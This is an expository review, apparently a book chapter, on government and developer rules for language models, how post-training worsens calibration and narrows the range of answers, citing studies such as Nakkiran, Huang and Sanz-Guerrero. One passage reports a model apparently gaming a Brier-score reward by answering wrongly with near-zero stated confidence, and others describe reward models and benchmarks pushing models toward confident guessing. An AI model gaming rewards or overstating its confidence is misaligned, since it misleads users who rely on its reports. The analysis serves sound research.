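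A government can add its own rules to the developer's. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from manipulating answers in favor of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

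The order's neutrality is contestable, since it names the doctrines of one political side. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless a user's prompt asks for them or the user can readily find out about them. A company can meet this transparency requirement, and so keep its own judgments, by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

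On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. Vendors must at least supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarizes how a model works and where it fails, and give users a way to report problems. Agencies that need more detail can ask about training, system prompts and bias tests. The policy therefore relies mostly on documentation. It also gives the government influence over commercial models, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers.

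China's rules apply to services offered to the public and regulate more of the training process. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. The same article calls for providers to make output more accurate and reliable. Providers must also write clear labeling rules, train the people who label data and check samples of their work.

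*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets numerical thresholds. A provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A model therefore cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question. It must also give answers that the assessors find acceptable.

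### Whether outsiders can contest the rules

Many people find it troubling that a company or a government can overrule millions of authors by writing a paragraph. Defenders of written rules reply that without them, nobody can see what is influencing the model. In a 2023 post about its first constitution, Anthropic pointed out that human feedback had previously determined a model's values implicitly, whereas written principles are easier to understand and adjust. Lodoen and Orchard similarly conclude that a chatbot's users have no way of knowing who its annotators were or what biases they had.

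Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, writes that every developer builds a moral philosophy into its models through its choice of training data, preferences and refusals, whether or not it publishes one. Rozenshtein works at Anthropic but criticizes the values in its constitution as distinctly Western and liberal, centered on the autonomous individual. Users from traditions that put family or collective harmony first may reasonably ask why these values should guide their assistant.

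Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them. Anthropic argues that it also lets people tell which of a model's behaviors are intended. When OpenAI removed passages from the Model Spec in which it had asked models to love humanity and be curious, it described them as style guidance, and within days Mowshowitz objected that they were not. Nobody could have raised a comparable objection if forty contractors had gradually stopped rewarding curiosity. Rater habits become partly visible when a developer releases the comparisons its raters made, as Anthropic did in 2022, but most developers don't release them.

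The published text is also incomplete. Askell and colleagues mention further guidelines, some of which Anthropic may use mainly in training and not publish widely. Their examples include guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. Such a guideline could determine which experts a model relies on, so it may influence factual answers more than the general passages on honesty do. Anthropic promises that these guidelines will be consistent with the constitution, but outsiders cannot check the unpublished ones.

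Even a public rule may not describe what the model does. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply with the Spec, but describes its set of prompts as small for such a broad document. Finding out how a model treats disputed questions therefore requires testing it as well as reading the rules.

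Publishing a rule also doesn't give its readers the power to change it. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not explained who must approve amendments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls for protections of fundamental rights and for outside checks in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. Shany objects in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the text is hard for the public to use because Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude. If so, most people affected by the rules will depend on a few critics to read them.

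### Asking the public to help write them

Two projects have tried to involve the public earlier. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a chatbot. Participants could propose statements and vote on each other's on Polis, a website for large-scale deliberation. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The organizers combined the statements that had broad support into a public constitution. About half of it overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

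Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social categories. Anthropic later gave Claude 3 a principle from the experiment on respect for disability rights.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the organizers looked for statements that both groups supported, dropping those that divided them. The public therefore helped write only the rules on which most people already agreed, and Anthropic still had to decide the disputed ones.

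For its collective alignment project of August 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from a range of countries rank possible answers to prompts about contested values and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied, turned the recurring conflicts into proposed amendments, and adopted some of them. It rejected an amendment that would have let its models write political content tailored to particular groups, citing the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion, and postponed a change on erotica for adults. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence of what people want, but OpenAI kept the authority to act on it.

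## Why post-training harms calibration, and what restores it

Raters, AI judges and written rules change both the answers a model gives and how reliable its confidence in them is. Developers mostly don't intend the second change. Base models tend to be well calibrated, and the reason helps explain why post-training harms calibration.

### Easy improvements in pre-training

Suppose a base model gives its favored answer a probability of 70% on a large group of two-answer questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Because next-token loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies, the model could reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 by lowering its confidence to 60% across the group, without learning anything new about any single question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation of calibration on cases like this.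 A miscalibrated model could always lower its loss by adjusting its confidence, and pre-training should find the adjustments that are easy to learn.

On a multiple-choice test, the model's confidence is the probability of one letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each wording has its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question, group the ones that mean the same, and call the share of the largest group the model's semantic confidence. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, across all the questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time.

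Next-token loss does not refer to meanings, so it is surprising that it produces this kind of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule that adjusts its semantic confidence would lower its loss. One such rule is "whenever the confidence is 70%, make every wording of the favored answer less likely". To follow it, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up with an answer that means Paris before it has settled on any wording. This kind of estimate is easy to make for a question about capitals but hard for a math problem that takes ten steps to solve. The explanation also assumes that pre-training finds all the easy adjustments, which is plausible but only partially proven.

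The experiments fit the theory well. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but its share of the sampled answers was much lower than its accuracy.

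The theory only covers questions that resemble the training text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. A base model may be right on 60% of all the questions it answers with 60% confidence, but wrong on every one that someone picked because most people get it wrong, such as whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker.

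### Why rewards don't have this effect

Statisticians call a score "proper" if a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. Next-token loss is proper, but average reward is not. Take a group of two-answer questions on which a calibrated model gives its favored answer 60% of the time and that answer is right 60% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model gives its favored answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

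$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds formula puts the optimum at 92%. Training has achieved something, because the model's sampled answers are now right 58% of the time, up from 52%. But its confidence is 32 points too high. The reward in this example is an automatic check of correctness, so better raters would not have prevented the problem.

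To see which stage of training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions trained from it, one after SFT and one after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, since SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, but the comparison covers only one lineage.

SFT may harm calibration in other settings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a Llama 3.1 lineage through its training stages and found that SFT already narrowed the choice of the first token. Preference training then widened the gap between the top candidate and the runner-up. A proper loss rewards calibration only on the data it is applied to, and SFT examples are often confident answers to questions the model might get wrong.

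### From GPT-4 to 2026

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.7 percentage points, which rose to 7.4 after reinforcement learning. The calculation includes all four options of each question, which keeps the figure low because most of them are wrong answers with low probabilities. A model that was certain of every answer and right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 20 points if we counted only its chosen answers, but 10 if we counted all four options.

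In the same report, GPT-4's base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of GPT-4's advantage appeared after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked whether the training data contained the test questions. If the gain was real, the training that made the model's confidence less reliable also made it better at rejecting popular errors, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks.

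Huang and colleagues made a much larger comparison in September 2026. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. They focused on confident errors, which are wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, because a system that refers doubtful answers to a human would let these through. The table shows the change from the base model to the post-trained one. The fourth column is derived from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

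| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 9.7 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 4.2 → 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 1.8 → 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 1.7 → 26.4 |
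| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 6.6 → 37.1 |

The paper's headline result is that confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. They rose partly because the post-trained models gave far more answers with at least 95% confidence, including correct ones. The fourth column shows how often each model's confident answers were wrong, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust one. A calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time at this level of confidence, and all five base models met that standard. The post-trained models were wrong 10% to 26% of the time, about three to ten times as often as their base models.

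The post-trained models also answered fewer questions correctly, which would make them overconfident even if their confidence had stayed the same. This lost accuracy explains well under half of the rise in ECE, since accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points while ECE rose by 24 to 36.

Chat formatting is a more serious complication. Post-trained models normally receive a question inside a template that marks the user's turn and the assistant's. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three models without the template, so that the post-trained models saw the same plain text as the base models. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. The base models made 63, 18 and 92. Removing the template therefore eliminated about half of the rise for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, which doesn't support Huang and colleagues'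 conclusion that the changed weights account for most of it. Even without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

After post-training, Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison, about 35 times as many as its base model. In the template test it makes 924, about 10 times as many. The effect has the same direction in every comparison, but its size evidently depends on details of the setup.

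One such detail may be the length of the answers. Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. If a model gives a single-token name a probability of 50% and answers with the name alone, its confidence is 50%. If the same name comes in a sentence of 20 tokens and the other 19 are certain, the confidence is 0.5 to the power of 1/20, or 97%. Assistants tend to answer in full sentences, so some of their measured confidence may come from the predictable words around the name.

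A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because each answer is one letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used one such test, MMLU, on six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Post-training improved accuracy in all six pairs, so lost accuracy cannot explain why calibration got worse. The average ECE was 6.2 points for the base models, 19.3 for the post-trained models without the chat template and 22.0 with it, so the changed weights caused most of the damage in this test.

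The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, with an ECE of 42 points at an accuracy of 58%. We would expect about the same from a model that was certain of every answer it gave. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but such a figure could hardly exceed 21 points at this accuracy, so the published numbers probably describe only the chosen answers. They are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.)

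None of this shows how well calibrated the leading assistants of 2026 are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The reports contained results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. OpenAI had published calibration results for GPT-4 but did not continue the practice. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases, and their review predates the newest releases. Most of the benchmarks in the reports already record whether each answer is right, so a developer would only need to record the model's confidence as well.

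### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its tokens, the agreement among its answers to a repeated question, or the answer it generates when asked how sure it is. Post-training affects these differently. Chatbot users usually see only the text, while automated systems may rely on the token probabilities.

Huang and colleagues found that agreement among a model's repeated answers, which any chatbot user can check, helped tell right answers from wrong ones in base models but barely did so in post-trained ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer showed more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for a useless test. It was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. They also sampled ten more answers to each question on which a post-trained model had made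 a confident error, and 68.4% of the errors proved stable, with the model repeatedly naming the same wrong person or place. Some of this repetition is to be expected, because answers with a token probability above 95% tend to recur.

Other results on agreement are less discouraging. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four older post-trained models had ECEs between 5 and 14 points on trivia questions when confidence was based on repeated answers. The post-trained Mistral-7B had an ECE of 7 points by this measure, but 34 points when confidence was based on its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The comparison isn't clean because the questions differed, but it shows that a model's calibration on one measure of confidence may be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

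Early results from asking models to state their confidence were promising. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that its answer was correct. These stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its answers when generating them. This suggests that post-training can distort a model's answer probabilities without removing all its information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

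Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are more pessimistic. They showed models each of the four options in turn and asked for the probability that it was correct, as a percentage. The average ECE was 39 points for base models and 61 for post-trained models in the chat format. A model that claimed certainty about every option would score 75, because three of the four are wrong. Many of the post-trained models therefore expressed high confidence in nearly every option. Tian and colleagues mainly asked about answers the model had chosen itself, which is an easier test and closer to ordinary use.

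Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, changing only whether the answer was in the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 18 points when the models gave a percentage and by 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". AI judges' preference for text from their own model family might come from its style or quality, but neither can explain the difference here because the text was identical.

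This suggests a simple remedy: copy the assistant's answer into a new message as if the user had written it, then ask the assistant how confident it is that the answer is correct. In the experiment, this lowered ECE by 18 points for percentages and 26 points for the verbal scale. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because extra skepticism helps an assistant less if it is usually right. Three quarters of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so anything that made the models more skeptical would have improved their calibration.

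### Rewards for sounding sure

Rewards that favor one answer over another can make a model overconfident, and so can a reward model that favors confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not the answers are correct. This may come partly from raters' dislike of hedging.

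Even a weak preference for confident wording would matter. If raters chose the confident wording of an answer over a hedged one 55% of the time, and the model originally used the two equally often, training at β = 0.1 would raise the confident wording's share to 88%. Confident wording earns the same bonus whether the answer is right or wrong, so the wording no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

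In an extreme case from Leng and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B had to answer grade-school mathematics problems without working through them. After ordinary RLHF, it got 11% right and had an ECE of 88 points, so it must have expressed almost complete confidence throughout. The SFT model's ECE was already 86 points, so RLHF did not cause most of the error. On two other tests, of science and common sense, RLHF slightly improved calibration, partly because the model got more questions right. A reward model's bias towards confidence is therefore one of several influences on calibration, and the others can outweigh it.

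Leng and colleagues then changed the reward to account for the model's stated confidence. The better of their two versions had an ECE of 4.6 points on the common-sense test, compared with 17.3 after ordinary RLHF, and about the same accuracy. Its ECE on the mathematics problems was still 80 points.

Benchmark scoring has a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, points out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident errors more than abstention. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. OpenAI's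 2025 rules for its models already ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but a reward that scores the two equally works against such a rule.

### Adjusting the finished model

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. A developer divides a finished model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number τ before converting them into probabilities. With two answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/τ, so τ = 2 turns 90:10 into 75:25. The developer picks the τ that gives the lowest loss on a set of questions with known answers. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

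Jin and colleagues' results show both the strength and the weakness of the method. When they chose τ on questions like those in the test, the ECE of their four models was between 2 and 6 points. When they chose it on general instructions and tested on exam questions, results were mixed:

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Retraining (CALM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 |
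| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 |

Temperature scaling worsened the expected calibration error (ECE) of two models. A single temperature can correct a model's average overconfidence on one kind of question, but average overconfidence varies by kind of question, and a general assistant has to answer all kinds.

The last column shows Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, which retrains the model to spread its probability more widely while still fitting its training examples. CALM improved the ECE of all four models, but Mistral-7B's large gain came with a drop in accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the model's original accuracy, which allowed quite large losses.

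Prompts and other adjustments at the time of answering seem to remove few confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five on Llama 3 8B, including voting among ten samples and asking the model to check its own answer, and none removed more than 8.3% of these errors. Instructing the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6%, but the model also stopped giving a third of its correct answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

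If reinforcement learning causes overconfidence because its reward is not proper, an obvious remedy is to add a proper score to the reward. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) does this. The model gives an answer and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$z - (c - z)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper score first used for weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

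$$p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model's expected reward is highest when it states $c = p$, its real chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still does best by picking the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward needs its first term because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and receive a perfect score. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). In one of its results, a small Gemma 4 model has an accuracy of zero and an ECE of about 5 points, presumably because it answered wrongly or declined every time and stated a confidence near 5%.

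The reward can also depend on what a reader learns from a longer text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B to express its uncertainty in paragraphs, and had a simulated reader answer questions using them. The reader's answers were better calibrated with these paragraphs than with text from GPT-4, a much more capable model that had received no special instructions about uncertainty.

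*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) trains a model without reference answers. The model generates several solutions to each problem, and training favors the ones in which it was most confident. This improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without harming accuracy. The method probably depends on the model already being more confident in answers that are more likely to be correct. If a model confidently believed the myth that shaving thickens hair, this training would make it more confident.

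Both RLCR and penalties for wrong answers require knowing which answers are correct, so they work only on questions with an answer key or an automatic check. If raters decide what counts as correct, the model learns to predict the raters' approval. A stated confidence of 80% would then mean that four in five raters would accept the answer.

### Putting a ceiling on DPO

Huang and colleagues changed DPO itself. For every comparison, DPO widens the margin by which the model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The pressure to widen the margin weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, and when each pair has only one judgment, there is no opposing judgment to limit it. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still lower its loss by becoming more certain.

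Their version stops rewarding the model once the margin, multiplied by β, reaches a ceiling of

$$3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln V}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls to about 1.4 when it is as uncertain as possible. In terms of the Bradley-Terry formula, training stops once the model implies a 98% chance that a rater would prefer the chosen answer in the first case, or 80% in the second.

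After a normal single pass through the data, the ceiling reduced confident errors by between 2.4% and 10.8%, depending on the starting model. The paper's larger figure, a 35.3% reduction, comes from a deliberately long run of eight passes on Mistral-7B. Standard DPO produced 2,409 confident errors in that run, and DPO with the ceiling produced 1,559. Accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with the ceiling. The ceiling made no real difference for Qwen3-8B, whose margins grew little under standard DPO.

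Even over ten passes of training, the ceiling mostly prevented further damage. The post-trained Mistral model made about 1,600 confident errors at the start and 1,480 at the end, while the base model had made only 97 in the main comparison. ECE rose from 28 to 36 points with the ceiling and from 28 to 41 without it.

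## One answer where people disagree

Calibration can only be measured on questions that have right answers. Suppose a city asks its residents whether to close the main street to cars, and 60% say yes, 15% say only at weekends, and 25% say no. The question has no right answer, but we can still compare a model's answers with the residents'.

### Distance from a population

A response distribution gives the share of answers that each option receives, from a group of people or from a model. The total variation distance (TVD) between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

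$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|,$$

which is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If a model answers "yes" 50% of the time, "only at weekends" 20% and "no" 30%, its distance from the residents is 0.10. A model that always answers "yes" has a distance of 0.40, because it never gives the answers of the other 40%. Picking one of the three options at random gives 0.27, so by this measure a model that knows nothing about the city does better than one that always gives the majority view.

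A model can also respect disagreement without matching the percentages. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism can answer from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a shopkeeper on the main street.

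A resident who asks a distributional model the question once gets a single view and may never hear the others, even though the model's answers, taken together, match the distribution of views in the city. An Overton model gives everyone much the same reply, but that reply includes the different views. A multiple-choice test cannot credit the model for including them. Much of the research on this subject requires models to choose an option, so it shows more about their forced choices than about how they would describe a debate.

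### Opinion polls in 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. They scored the match from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The score accounts for the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

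The base models best matched people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models best matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
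| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched all of these groups less well, including liberals. It moved towards liberals only in the sense that its match with them fell least. The main reason seems to be that, on most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, and described this as close to a caricature.

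The groups that OpenAI's models matched best look rather like the young graduates who rated answers for InstructGPT. But OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models, and Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the raters caused the match. The two models in the table may also have different base models. AI21's post-trained model behaved much like that company's base models, so training on human feedback does not always have this effect.

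Sorensen and colleagues later compared base and post-trained models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families on an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire. In almost every case, the base model's answers were closer to people's answers. The only exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and there they could not confirm which model was the base.

### Consensus and division

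More recent evidence shows that post-training can also bring a model closer to people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Their score compares a model's distribution $q$ with the human distribution $p$ and with an even spread over the options, $u$:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(p,u)}\right).$$

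A perfect match scores 100, and an even spread scores 0. On the street question, the model with the 50:20:30 split would score 62.5 and the model that always answers "yes" would score −50. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average of $\mathrm{TVD}(p,u)$ over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly divided.)

They compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even spread. Where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero at about 0.8. On the most divided questions, the base models did better. For a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76:24. The street question is at 0.85, so base models would probably have a slight advantage on it.

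This is what we should expect if preference training amplifies majorities. But the base models' success on divided questions may have little to do with what they learned about public opinion. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers will do well whenever people are evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about what they think. Several base models were hardly better than an even spread overall. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 before post-training and 16.6 after, and the best base model scored only 15.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a post-trained model from early 2025, had the highest score in the study, 40.8.

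Hu and colleagues also tested the two groups of models differently. They read the base models' answer probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. When they read the post-trained models' own answer probabilities instead, the scores were much lower, and often far below zero. The headline comparison therefore understates how narrow the post-trained models' own answers are, because their scores also reflect their ability to describe other people's opinions.

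### Agreement within and between models

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and had ten people choose between them. They then asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times. When the ten people were evenly split, an average of over 91% of a model's 20 replies favored the same course of action.

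Different models also tended to agree with one another. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families and found at least 83% agreement, however divided people were. If each model had chosen between two answers by coin toss, the more common answer would have averaged 62%, because ten tosses seldom split evenly. A user who is unhappy with one assistant's advice is therefore unlikely to get different advice from another.

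Some of the dilemmas were probably less evenly balanced than they looked. If 70% of the public favored one action, ten people chosen at random would still split five and five about one time in ten. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action rather than recommend both, which removed the most obvious way for an assistant to acknowledge a disagreement. They tested no base models, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the agreement comes from post-training and how much from similar training corpora.

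*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave similar answers even when they could answer freely. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies to ordinary requests. The replies differed in whether they expressed secular or traditional values, and in whether they focused on self-expression or on economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely in every country. The English replies of all 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of the people's own scores fell. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and security-minded replies.

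This sameness limits what raters can teach a model. Raters usually choose among up to four replies, and when a model generated four in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If none of the replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" is religious, a rater who would have preferred a religious one can't record that preference, so recruiting more varied raters would not help much. The models could write traditional replies, though. When asked for four replies that represented diverse values, they included a traditional one 60% of the time.

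### How many different answers

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured narrowing by generating ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouping answers with similar wording. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 distinct groups per question, and the post-trained version averaged 3.58.

These two numbers come from a single model family, with answers of at most 40 tokens. On a subset of 50 questions, the post-trained model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30 when Liu allowed 200 tokens. Post-training narrowed other families' answers far less, from 9.28 groups to 8.01 for a Mistral model and from 9.46 to 9.31 for a Llama model. Grouping by wording can also separate answers that make the same point. When Liu grouped the post-trained Qwen model's answers by meaning, all ten fell into one group on 79% of the full test's 790 questions,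 compared with 40% when grouped by wording.

TruthfulQA questions have correct answers. In one of Liu's examples, the model gives ten versions of the reply that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and leaving out other theories does readers no harm. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can make answers more uniform, but it is not evidence about how post-training affects answers to questions of opinion.

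*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* includes prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values and contested topics. After post-training, the Think model line's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's. Its repeated answers still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct line's answers had also converged in the positions they took. The paper leaves open whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence. Models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, mostly with automatic checks, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average over all 15 tasks. This is less surprising given that rewards for correct mathematics or code put little pressure on the opinions a model expresses.

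### Where models narrow no more than other methods

Some narrowing comes from predicting what people will say. If everything we know about a voter makes "agree" 60% likely, our best guess is "agree". We would make the same guess for every similar voter, so our predictions would show no disagreement even though 40% of these voters disagree.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters to test how much of the narrowing this explains. They gave three language models a respondent's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on answers from the same survey. The random forest's predictions had 72% of the spread of the real answers. Two of the language models had more, 84% and 85%, and the third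 had slightly less, 67%. All four had less than half the real spread on the question of whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections.

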